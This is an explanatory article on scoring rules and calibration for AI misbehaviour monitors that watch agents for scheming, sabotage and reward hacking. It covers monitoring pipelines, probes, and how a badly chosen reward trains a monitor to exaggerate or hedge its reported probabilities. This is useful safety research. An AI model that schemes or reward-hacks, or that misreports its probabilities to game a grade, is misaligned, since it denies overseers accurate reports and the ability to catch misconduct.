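# Which scoring rules make AI misbehaviour monitors honest about their uncertainty

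## What a misbehaviour monitor reports and what makes the report honest

A misbehaviour monitor is a model or classifier that reads what another AI system did and scores it for misbehaviour. Misbehaviour can include sabotage, data theft, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's grading to earn a high mark) and scheming (covertly pursuing goals the system's developers never intended). The monitor reads a transcript, which is a record of one task that contains the instructions, the commands the AI system ran, their results, and sometimes the reasoning the system wrote as it worked.

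Few transcripts contain misbehaviour and many look odd for innocent reasons, so a monitor can seldom determine whether misbehaviour occurred, but it can give a probability. How much to trust that probability depends largely on how developers graded the monitor while building it. Some grading methods reward the monitor most for reporting the probability that the evidence supports, while others reward it more for reporting a different one or don't score the probability at all.

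### Kinds of monitor

The quickest monitor to build is a language model with a prompt, which is how Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a monitor in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. Their monitor receives the transcript of an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line), without the agent's private reasoning. It writes an analysis and ends with a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A new prompt turns the same model into a different monitor, so researchers can easily try many.

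Developers can also train a classifier by adjusting a language model's weights on labelled examples until it separates bad ones from harmless ones. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes such classifiers as effective against jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The classifiers are also expensive, and one about as capable as the model it guards can double the cost of answering a query.

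Probes are far cheaper to run because they are small classifiers that use the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers it computes anyway as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind, which multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by learned weights, then averages over the whole input. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text, so some of the paper's newer designs keep the highest-scoring token or window instead. The best probes roughly match a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They are designed to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, not misbehaviour by Gemini itself, but probes can also detect misbehaviour by a model. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire,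 describes probes that detect reward hacking.

Monitors also differ in what they read. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues distinguish monitors that read only the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts), those that read only actions and final answers, and those that read everything. They write that OpenAI generally uses the last kind in practice.

### What follows a flag

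A monitor raises a flag when its output crosses a threshold, and then a person or another system has to respond. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how this works at OpenAI and Anthropic, which run monitors over the transcripts of agents that do the companies' own work, including safety research and model training. The monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted. Human reviewers read what the monitors flag, judge whether it is concerning and decide what to do.

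Monitoring may involve several stages before a person looks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human response. OpenAI also monitors its models during training, according to *How we measure alignment* (2026).

OpenAI's monitor can also stop a conversation, according to *Misalignment monitoring*, the company's documentation for developers who build on its models. A flag from the monitor means only that the agent's actions need review, and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describe blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach,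 and report that language models now commonly do this monitoring. Governments also use monitors themselves, as noted in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Adding a transcript to a reading queue takes a few minutes of someone's time. Cutting off a customer in the middle of legitimate work does more harm, so it calls for stronger evidence.

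### Flags, suspicion scores and probabilities

A monitor's output can take three forms, and people often run them together.

A flag is a yes or a no. The prompted Gemini classifiers that Kramár and colleagues tested return one directly. Their probes return a number between 0 and 1, which counts as a yes if it exceeds a threshold. Either way, the flag supports only one response, at one level of caution, and a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the case was borderline or blatant.

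A suspicion score only ranks transcripts. On the 1-to-10 scale used by Storf and colleagues, an 8 is more suspicious than a 6, but the scale doesn't fix how many of the transcripts scored 8 contain scheming. If the monitor refuses or gives no readable score, the program records a 5, which is a reasonable stopgap as a middle rank. If that 5 were read as a probability of 50%, it would happen to fit their test data, half of which is scheming, but it would be far too high for ordinary traffic.

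A monitor's probabilities should match how often misbehaviour occurs. If it reports 5% for each of 200 transcripts, about ten of them should contain misbehaviour. Teams that respond differently can use the same probability, since each can act at its own threshold.

Evaluators can ask a monitor for probabilities but use them only to rank transcripts. METR asked its monitors for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a transcript deserved a flag, then set each monitor's threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would exceed it. If a monitor had halved all its reports, its threshold would have halved too, and the same transcripts would have been flagged. This is a fair way to compare monitors at the same false alarm rate, which was METR's purpose, but it does not test whether a report of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the transcript deserves a flag.

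### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, a base rate of 2%. A monitor flags 16 of these 20 transcripts and 49 of the 980 benign ones. Its detection rate, the share of transcripts with misbehaviour it flags, is 16/20, or 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of benign transcripts it flags, is 49/980, or 5%.

How often a flag is right depends on the base rate of misbehaviour, so a reviewer can't work it out from these two rates alone. Here the monitor raised 65 flags and 16 were right, about one in four. With the same two rates, on 500 bad and 500 benign transcripts, it would raise 400 correct flags and 25 false ones, so 94% would be right. Guan and colleagues make the same point with a monitor that is right on 99% of bad cases and 99% of benign ones. The share of its flags that are correct still drops steeply as benign cases come to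 dominate. Storf and colleagues expect scheming to be rare, so they worry that even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm its human auditors with false alarms.

Two further properties, calibration and discrimination, describe the probabilities behind the flags. A monitor is well calibrated if, among the transcripts to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* contain misbehaviour. If it reports 10% for 200 transcripts and 20 of them are bad, it is calibrated at that value; if only four are bad, its reports there are five times too high. Discrimination is the ability to separate bad transcripts from benign ones, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. A monitor that gives every bad transcript 0.2% and every benign one 0.1% discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated, because all the transcripts it rates at 0.2% contain misbehaviour.

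### What honesty means for software

Honesty sounds like a trait of character, but for a monitor it can be a plain relation between two numbers. One is the report, the probability that the monitor outputs. The other is the belief, the probability that the monitor's evidence supports. Write *Y* = 1 if a transcript contains misbehaviour and *Y* = 0 if it does not, and let *X* stand for everything the monitor can extract from the transcript. The belief is then

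*q* = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*),

which is the share of misbehaviour among all the transcripts that look the same to this monitor. A report *r* is honest when *r* = *q*.

What a monitor can learn from a transcript depends partly on the monitor's abilities. Guan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that knows no French and has to watch a model that writes in French. All the French transcripts look alike to it, so its honest report for each of them is the share of French transcripts that contain misbehaviour. A monitor can therefore be honest even when it lacks the skill to make its reports more than close to useless.

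In practice, nobody observes *q*. A developer may learn from an investigation whether a transcript was bad or benign, but a report of 5% is compatible with either outcome. A grade computed from reports and outcomes can favour honest reports over others only across many transcripts.

### Three monitors, one body of evidence

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts. A monitor can sort them into three groups, but it has no evidence that distinguishes the transcripts within a group.

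| Group | Transcripts | Chance of misbehaviour | Expected cases | Monitor A reports | Monitor B reports | Monitor C reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.14% |
| Middle | 900 | 5% | 45 | 5% | 50% | 1.14% |
| High | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60% | 99% | 1.14% |
| All | 10,000 | 1.14% | 114 | | | |

All three monitors have the same evidence and so the same beliefs, those in the third column. Monitor A reports them and is honest.

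Monitor B's reports are too high overall, adding up to 639 expected cases when there are 114. But it puts the groups in the same order as A, so it discriminates just as well. A developer with enough labelled transcripts could correct this by recalibration, which maps a monitor's raw scores to probabilities without changing their order.

Calibration is necessary for honesty but far from sufficient, as monitor C shows. C gives every transcript the base rate of 1.14%, and since 1.14% of all transcripts contain misbehaviour, it is perfectly calibrated. It is still not honest, because its evidence supports three different numbers and it reports only one. Recalibration cannot fix this, since the reports no longer show which transcript came from which group. If C could not tell the groups apart, 1.14% would be its belief and the report would be honest, as with the monitor that knows no French.

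The differences between the monitors cost money. Suppose a human review costs $50 and always finds any misbehaviour, and each case found is worth $10,000. A review then pays for itself whenever the chance of misbehaviour exceeds 0.5%. A company that follows Monitor A reviews the 1,000 transcripts in the middle and high groups, spending $50,000 to find an expected 105 cases. Monitors B and C give every transcript a probability above 0.5%, so a company that follows either one reviews all 10,000. It spends another $450,000 to find an expected nine more cases, worth $90,000.

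### How a metric creates an incentive

A monitor can have an incentive even if, like a probe, it has no desires. An incentive, in the sense used here, exists when one report earns a better expected grade than another and the process that produces the monitor favours better grades. This definition doesn't depend on whether large language models have anything like motives. A grade can shape a monitor in three ways.

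The training objective is the most direct influence on whether a monitor's report is honest. Kramár and colleagues train their probes by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments to the weights that each lower an average penalty. The penalty is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the report equals the belief. Training therefore pushes the probe towards reporting honest probabilities, at least for the mix of examples in the training data.

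A metric also affects monitors through selection, when researchers grade many candidates and keep the best. A prompt's grade only determines whether researchers keep it. Storf and colleagues used prompt sweeps and an automated optimiser to develop their prompted monitors, and tracked a partial AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank bad transcripts above benign ones at low false-alarm rates. Selecting on this measure does not favour Monitor A over Monitor B, because their rankings are identical.

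Both kinds of metric can shape the same monitor. Kramár and colleagues train each probe with cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the probe reports, and then choose its threshold to minimise a weighted combination of false alarms and misses. They also use a similar combination as the target when AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, searches for new probe designs. These error rates depend only on which side of the threshold a score falls, so the training objective alone is not enough to predict what the finished monitor's scores will mean.

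In the third route, developers train a language-model monitor by reinforcement learning. The model produces reports, a program gives each report a reward, and training makes highly rewarded reports more likely. The model can learn a general policy for turning evidence into whatever number gets the highest reward. If its prompt describes the grading rule, it may even adapt to that rule without further training.

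An invented reward shows how this could produce Monitor B. Any report of 50% or more counts as a flag. A flag earns 30 points on a bad transcript and loses 1 point on a benign one, and no flag earns nothing. The developer chose these numbers because missed sabotage is much worse than a wasted review. For a transcript in the middle group, a flag has an expected reward of 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.55 points, while an honest report of 5% earns zero. Over the 900 transcripts in that group, honest reports earn 495 fewer points than flags would on average, so training will move the reports up to 50% or beyond. In the low group, a flag loses almost a point on average, so those reports stay below 50%. Monitor B's 1%, 50% and 99% earn the highest expected reward, but so would many other sets of reports that flag the same transcripts.

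Hedging means reporting something other than the belief to improve the expected score, and it includes exaggeration as well as caution. In this case the developer could have had the same flags without hedging. Flagging improves the expected score when 30*q* exceeds 1 − *q*, which happens when the belief *q* exceeds 1/31, or about 3.2%. If the threshold were 3.2% instead of 50%, Monitor A's honest reports would flag exactly the middle and high groups and score just as well as Monitor B's.

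## Proper scoring rules and why they reward honest probabilities

Moving the threshold to 3.2% removed the incentive to exaggerate but didn't create one to report accurately. A monitor that reported 40% for the middle group instead of 5% would raise the same flags and earn the same points. To reward honest probabilities, the grade has to depend on the exact number reported, and the monitor's best option has to be reporting its actual belief.

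Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would reward weather forecasters for honest probabilities. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters were tempted into "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. The solution he proposed is still the most familiar proper scoring rule.

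### Scores and expected scores

A scoring rule is a formula S(*r*, *y*) that assigns a number to a report *r* and an outcome *y* (1 for misbehaviour, 0 for none). Here the number is a penalty, so lower is better. Some papers use a reward instead, which only flips the sign.

The monitor has to report without knowing the outcome, so what counts is the expected penalty. If the belief is *q*, the monitor pays S(*r*, 1) with probability *q* and S(*r*, 0) with probability 1 − *q*, which comes to

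*q* S(*r*, 1) + (1 − *q*) S(*r*, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever *q* is, no report has a lower expected penalty than *r* = *q*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. The distinction matters because a rule that gives every report the same penalty is proper, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*, but gives nobody a reason to be honest.

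A human forecaster's expected penalty depends on that person's own belief. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, warn against calling *q* the "true" probability, because two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same event. For a monitor, the expected penalty is the average penalty over all the transcripts it cannot distinguish from one another.

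The same holds for a stream of varied transcripts. A theorem in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) shows that the overall average of a strictly proper score is lowest only if the report equals the belief for practically every body of evidence that comes up.

### The Brier score

The Brier score charges the squared difference between report and outcome, (*r* − *y*)². With belief *q*, the expected penalty is

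*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*qr* + *q* = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The report appears only in the first term, which is zero when *r* = *q* and positive otherwise. Only an honest report therefore minimises the expected penalty, so the rule is strictly proper. A report that is ten percentage points too high or too low adds 0.01 to the expected penalty. The second term is the expected penalty for an honest report. It comes from the monitor's remaining uncertainty and is largest, at 0.25, when the belief is 50%.

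Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it gives twice these values and ranges from 0 to 2.

On the 10,000 transcripts of the earlier example, the expected Brier scores are 0.0076 for Monitor A, 0.0113 for Monitor C and 0.0274 for Monitor B. Lower is better, so Monitor A does best, as it must under a proper scoring rule. Monitor B does worse than Monitor C, which reports the base rate for every transcript, mainly because B reports 50% for 900 transcripts whose chance of misbehaviour is 5%. Each of those reports raises the transcript's expected score by 0.45², or about 0.2.

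### The log score

The log score charges −ln *r* if the transcript contains misbehaviour and −ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't. Only the probability given to what actually happened counts. The expected penalty is

*L*(*r*) = −*q* ln *r* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*),

and its derivative with respect to the report is

*L*′(*r*) = −*q*/*r* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*) = (*r* − *q*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)).

The denominator is positive for any report strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when the report is below the belief, zero when the two are equal, and positive when the report is above it. The expected penalty therefore again has its only minimum at *r* = *q*.

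The logarithmic score is an older name for the cross-entropy that Kramár and colleagues use to train their probes. It gives an infinite penalty to a monitor that reports 0% for a transcript that contains misbehaviour, or 100% for one that doesn't. The Brier score would give a penalty of 1 in either case.

### Two scores that look reasonable

Squares and logarithms may seem fussy. A developer could simply charge the distance between report and outcome, |*r* − *y*|, which is known as the linear score. Its expected value is

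*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r* = *q* + *r*(1 − 2*q*),

a straight line in *r*, and a sloping straight line has its lowest point at one end. If the belief is below 50%, the best report is 0. If it is above 50%, the best report is 1. With a belief of 0.3, a monitor expects to pay 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for reporting that misbehaviour is impossible. Since misbehaviour is rare, most beliefs are far below 50%, and a monitor trained on this score would learn to report 0 for almost everything.

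Jolliffe and Stephenson derive a condition that explains the failure. Raising the reported probability slightly increases the penalty if the transcript is benign and decreases it if the transcript is bad. If the monitor believes the transcript is bad with probability *q*, these two changes cancel on average only when their ratio is *q* to 1 − *q*. A proper score must therefore have a ratio of *r* to 1 − *r* at every report *r*. The Brier score meets this condition, with rates of 2*r* and 2(1 − *r*), and so does the log score, with rates of 1/(1 − *r*) and 1/*r*. The linear score's two rates are always equal, so it meets the condition only at 50%.

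Accuracy has a milder flaw. It treats a report above 50% as a verdict of misbehaviour and a report below 50% as a verdict of "benign", and it gives a penalty of 1 for each wrong verdict. No report can beat the honest one, because the honest report always gives the verdict more likely to be right. But any other report on the same side of 50% gives the same verdict and receives the same penalty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) lists this rule, the zero-one score, as proper but not strictly proper.

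The table gives the expected penalties for a belief of 0.3.

| Report | Linear | Brier | Log | Wrong verdict at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.70 |

A monitor can have high accuracy even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Monitor A's reports of 0.1%, 5% and 60% have an expected accuracy of 99.06%. A monitor that reported 49%, 49% and 51% for the same three groups would have the same expected accuracy, although its first number is 490 times too high.

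### Every proper score comes from a curve

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules, and one picture describes them all. The picture is easier to draw with rewards than with penalties, so for now a score is the negative of the penalty, and higher is better.

Let G(*q*) be the expected reward for honestly reporting a belief *q* between 0 and 1. For the Brier score, G(*q*) = −*q*(1 − *q*). Plotted against *q*, this curve is a shallow bowl that equals 0 at *q* = 0 and *q* = 1 and falls to −0.25 at *q* = 0.5.

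If a monitor reports 0.3 whatever its belief *q*, its expected reward plotted against *q* is a straight line, because it is a weighted average of two fixed numbers. The line runs from −0.09 at *q* = 0, the reward for reporting 0.3 on a benign transcript, to −0.49 at *q* = 1, the reward for reporting 0.3 on a bad one. It touches the bowl at *q* = 0.3 and lies below it everywhere else, so it is a tangent. The gap between the line and the bowl is (0.3 − *q*)², which is the expected reward the monitor loses by reporting 0.3 instead of *q*.

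This works for any proper score. Each report has its own straight line, and the best report at a given belief is the one whose line is highest there. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, so it never bends downwards. Under a proper score, honest reports reach that edge, so G is convex.

The argument also runs backwards. Draw any convex curve G, take its tangent at *r*, and read the two rewards off the tangent's ends:

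S(*r*, 1) = G(*r*) + (1 − *r*)G′(*r*) and S(*r*, 0) = G(*r*) − *r*G′(*r*).

A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so the score is strictly proper.

Both failures are visible in this picture. The curve for accuracy is a V, and all reports below 50% share its left arm as their tangent. The lines of the linear score all cross at *q* = 0.5. The line for a report of 0.3 touches the upper edge only there, rather than at *q* = 0.3, the belief it is supposed to reward.

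John McCarthy published the result in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. In a letter about the paper, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as paying a weatherman in such a way that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities. He also conceded that a reader had found an error affecting the case of only two possible kinds of weather. This case matters here because a monitor's question has only two possible answers. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of the theorem that covers it.

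Another curve, G(*q*) = √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), produces the spherical score, which Waghmare and Ziegel trace to a 1964 paper by Roby. Its reward is the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, divided by √(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²). We can see why it is strictly proper by drawing the belief as an arrow from the origin to (*q*, 1 − *q*) and the report as an arrow to (*r*, 1 − *r*). Dividing by the length of the report arrow leaves only its direction. The expected reward is then the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. This is greatest when they point the same way, which happens only if *r* = *q*. For a belief of 0.3, the expected reward is 0.76 for an honest report and 0.70 for a report of 0.

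### A proper score as an average over thresholds

Another construction, by the statistician Mark Schervish, ties proper scores to the decisions people make with the reports. Suppose a team acts on a transcript whenever the report exceeds some threshold *c*. The monitor receives a penalty of *c* if the team acts on a benign transcript and 1 − *c* if it fails to act on a bad one. Acting then has the lower expected penalty exactly when the monitor's belief that the transcript is bad exceeds *c*, so an honest report always leads to the better decision. This score is proper for any *c*, but never strictly proper. Setting *c* = 1/2 gives accuracy, up to a factor of two, and the earlier reward of 30 points for a correct flag becomes proper with *c* = 1/31.

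Now imagine many teams, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, and add up the charges. If the transcript is bad, the teams with thresholds above *r* fail to act, and the total is

∫ from *r* to 1 of (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *r*)²/2.

If the behaviour is benign, the teams with thresholds below the reported probability *r* act needlessly, and their total loss is *r*²/2, half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) instead, so that extreme thresholds count for more, makes the total exactly the log score.

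Gneiting and Raftery show more generally that, under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of this kind. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds between 0 and 1, however small, carries some weight, because any misreport then crosses weighted thresholds and worsens the expected score. How to spread the weight when misbehaviour is rare is a separate question.

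Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster that misreports its probability always worsens its expected score, but the penalty can be tiny in ranges of probability where the score puts little weight. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same language model to forecast news events under five strictly proper scores, changing nothing else. On 965 new questions, the model trained on the log score had an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. For the model trained on a score with nearly all its weight around 50%, the gap was 9.5 points, not much better than the untrained model's 11.0. Most of the five scores had only one training run, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the scores clearly produced different forecasters even though honest reporting is optimal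 under all of them.

### What propriety assumes

*AlphaBet* (2026), which concerns training language models to forecast events, names two ways a forecast can go wrong. The information gap is the difference between the probability that the full record would support and the one that the forecaster's own context supports. The reporting gap is the difference between that second probability and the one the forecaster states. A proper scoring rule addresses the reporting gap, but it gives a monitor no information about the transcript.

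A proper scoring rule does, however, reward a monitor for using more information. Suppose a monitor reports an honest 30% for a group of transcripts, then learns to use a clue that splits the group into equal halves with 10% and 50% chances of misbehaviour. If it reports those chances, its expected Brier penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

The proofs also assume that the reporter cares only about the expected score. A risk-averse person may shade a report to avoid a bad result, though Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, note that a designer who knows the person's attitude to risk can adjust the payments to cancel this effect. For software trained to lower an average penalty, risk aversion is less of a worry than a second reward that depends on the report. Suppose a monitor is scored with the Brier penalty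 but also receives a bonus of 0.1 times its report, perhaps because its raters like a vigilant monitor. It now does best by minimising (*r* − *q*)² − 0.1*r*, which gives *r* = *q* + 0.05, so a belief of 5% becomes a report of 10%. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show that any extra reward of this kind destroys strict propriety unless it is the same for every report.

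The training method can add an incentive besides the score. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point. Turtel and colleagues left this penalty out because it would have made the model trade off forecast quality against staying close to that starting point.

Contests also break the assumption. Lovén and colleagues cite work by Witkowski and others on forecasting competitions in which only the winner gets a prize. Forecasters in these competitions want the best chance of coming first, and extreme forecasts improve that chance even though they worsen the expected score. A team that tries fifty monitor prompts on a small test set and keeps the best-scoring one is running something close to such a contest, even if it scores every prompt with the Brier score.

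When a monitor chooses what its probability is about, the scoring rule also affects that choice. The monitor might name a specific kind of misbehaviour and say how likely that diagnosis is to be right. It earns one point if the diagnosis is correct and none if it is wrong, minus a proper penalty on the stated confidence in either case. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that this keeps the stated confidence honest under both the Brier and the log score, but the two can favour different diagnoses. With the Brier score, an honest monitor whose diagnosis has a chance *q* of being right expects to earn *q*², so a likelier diagnosis always scores higher on average. With the log score it expects *q* + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), which falls as *q* rises from 0 to about 0.27. A diagnosis with a 20% chance of being right therefore loses 0.30 points on average, which is worse than the zero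 the monitor would score by giving 0% confidence to a diagnosis it is certain is wrong.

The last two assumptions are that somebody finds out whether each scored transcript contains misbehaviour, and that the monitor's report doesn't affect whether it does. Both are doubtful for monitors in use. Reviewers mostly read what a monitor has flagged, and if a high reported probability stops an agent halfway through a task, there may be no way to learn what the agent would have done next.

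## The Brier decomposition and the reliability diagram

Suppose for now that investigators have established which transcripts in a test set contain misbehaviour. A developer can then average a proper score over the set and rank monitors by it, but the average doesn't show why one monitor ranks above another. A monitor with poor discrimination can have the same Brier score as one that only needs recalibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms, which measure these faults separately.

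### Murphy's three terms

Suppose a monitor reports only a few distinct probabilities. It gives the probability *r*ₖ to *n*ₖ of the *N* transcripts, and a share *f*ₖ of those contain misbehaviour. The base rate of misbehaviour over the whole test set is *b*.

A short derivation starts from the earlier formula for the expected Brier penalty, (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The same algebra works with an observed share in place of a belief, so the average penalty on the transcripts with report *r*ₖ is

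(*r*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² + *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ).

Now average this over all *N* transcripts. The average of *f*ₖ is *b*, and the average of *f*ₖ² is *b*² plus the variance of *f*ₖ. The second part therefore averages to *b*(1 − *b*) minus that variance, which gives

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. Reliability is the average squared gap between the reports and the observed frequencies. Despite the name, a higher value means a less reliable monitor, and a calibrated monitor has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies for the different reports lie from the base rate. It is subtracted, so higher resolution improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every monitor on the same test set.

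For the three monitors introduced earlier, with the expected number of cases in each group, the terms are:

| Monitor | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0 | 0.00370 | 0.01127 | 0.00757 |
| B (exaggerates) | 0.01982 | 0.00370 | 0.01127 | 0.02739 |
| C (always 1.14%) | 0 | 0 | 0.01127 | 0.01127 |

A's resolution is 0.9 × (0.001 − 0.0114)² + 0.09 × (0.05 − 0.0114)² + 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.0114)². The last term makes up 94% of the total, although it comes from only 100 of the 10,000 transcripts.

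B has the same resolution because it sorts the transcripts into the same groups. Its reliability term is 0.9 × 0.009² + 0.09 × 0.45² + 0.01 × 0.39², more than five times its resolution, so B scores worse than C.

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each term is also a difference between Brier scores. Reliability is the monitor's score minus the score it would get if each report were replaced with the observed frequency. Resolution is the score from always reporting the base rate minus the recalibrated score. Here A is what B becomes after recalibration, and C always reports the base rate. B's reliability is 0.02739 − 0.00757, its resolution is 0.01127 − 0.00757, and the uncertainty is C's score, 0.01127.

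A Brier score is hard to interpret without the uncertainty term. A score of 0.01 would be excellent on a test set where half the transcripts are bad, because the uncertainty is 0.25. At a base rate of 1.14%, the uncertainty is only about 0.0113, so the same score is barely better than always predicting the base rate. Even A, which is honest, removes only a third of the uncertainty, because it doesn't have enough evidence to decide most cases.

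C's dishonesty makes its resolution 0.00370 lower than its evidence allows, but does not change its reliability term. An honest monitor has a reliability term of zero and as much resolution as its evidence allows.

### Other proper scores, and refinement

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three terms. Uncertainty is the expected penalty for always reporting the base rate. Reliability is the average extra penalty for reporting *r*ₖ when the frequency is *f*ₖ, and resolution is the average extra penalty for reporting *b* when the frequency is *f*ₖ. Under the Brier score, these extra penalties are squared distances. Under the log score, the uncertainty in the example is 0.0623, A and B both have a resolution of 0.0306, and B's reliability is coincidentally also 0.0623. The totals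 are 0.0317 for A, 0.0623 for C and 0.0940 for B, the same order as under the Brier score.

Among calibrated monitors, only resolution affects the ranking. The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg proposed a way to compare such monitors without choosing a score. One calibrated monitor is at least as refined as another if someone who saw only the first monitor's reports could imitate the second's by merging some reports or adding random noise. A is more refined than C, because anyone can imitate C by ignoring A's reports and writing 1.14% every time. Bröcker shows that the more refined monitor has at least as much resolution under every proper score.

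Often neither of two monitors is more refined than the other. One monitor might recognise only the high group, reporting 60% there and 0.55% everywhere else, while a second recognises only the low group, reporting 0.1% there and 10.5% for the remaining 1,000 transcripts. Both are calibrated. Under the Brier score, the first has 3.6 times as much resolution as the second (0.00350 against 0.00097), but under the log score they are almost level (0.0221 and 0.0216). Yet the company that reviews every transcript above 0.5% would much prefer the second monitor, because the first would have it read all 10,000 transcripts.

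### Drawing a reliability diagram

The three terms are averages, so they don't show where on the scale a monitor goes wrong. A reliability diagram does, and it takes five steps to draw:

1. Sort the transcripts by report.
2. Cut the sorted list into bins. Ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide, are a common choice, and the one in NOAA's *Probability Verification*, a page from the US weather agency.
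3. For each bin, compute the average report and the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour.
4. Plot that share against the average report, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal.
5. Underneath, show how many transcripts each bin holds.

Points below the diagonal mean the reports are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. All three of B's points lie below it, at 1% reported against 0.1% observed, 50% against 5%, and 99% against 60%. A's three points lie on the diagonal. C has a single point, also on the diagonal, and only the chart of counts shows that C always reports the same value.

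In the reliability diagram, reliability is the average squared vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each point weighted by its number of transcripts. Resolution is the same weighted average, but with distances measured from a horizontal line at the base rate.

Siegert works through a real case with 27 forecasts, each giving the probability that a European summer would be warmer than the previous one.

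| Bin | Forecasts | Average forecast | Warmer summers | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 12% | 1 | 20% |
| 20–40% | 4 | 24% | 1 | 25% |
| 40–60% | 4 | 54% | 1 | 25% |
| 60–80% | 6 | 69% | 5 | 83% |
| 80–100% | 8 | 89% | 8 | 100% |

The middle point lies far below the diagonal, at 25% instead of 54%. But it is based on four summers, and if one more of them had been warm, it would have been at 50%. The reliability and resolution terms are also sensitive to how they are estimated. With these bins, reliability is about 0.022 and resolution is 0.125. When Siegert recalibrated the same forecasts with a smooth curve (logistic regression) instead of bins, reliability fell to 0.010 and resolution to 0.113.

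### How the bins change the result

Monitor A shows how much depends on the bins, since nothing about the monitor itself changes from row to row.

| How the developer bins A's reports | Measured resolution |
|---|---|
| One bin per distinct report | 0.00370 |
| Ten bins of equal width | 0.00350 |
| Ten bins of 1,000 transcripts each | 0.00097 |
| One bin | 0 |

Equal-width bins put 9,900 transcripts in the first bin, because 0.1% and 5% are both below 10%. Equal-count bins keep the low group separate but merge the whole middle group with the high group, which hides most of A's ability to separate the groups.

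Wide bins can also make a miscalibrated monitor look calibrated. Suppose a monitor reports 0.6% for the low group and 0% for the middle group. Both groups fall in the first bin, where the average report and the observed frequency are both 0.55%, so the point sits on the diagonal. Yet the monitor assigned a probability of 0% to all 900 transcripts in the middle group, and 45 of them contain misbehaviour.

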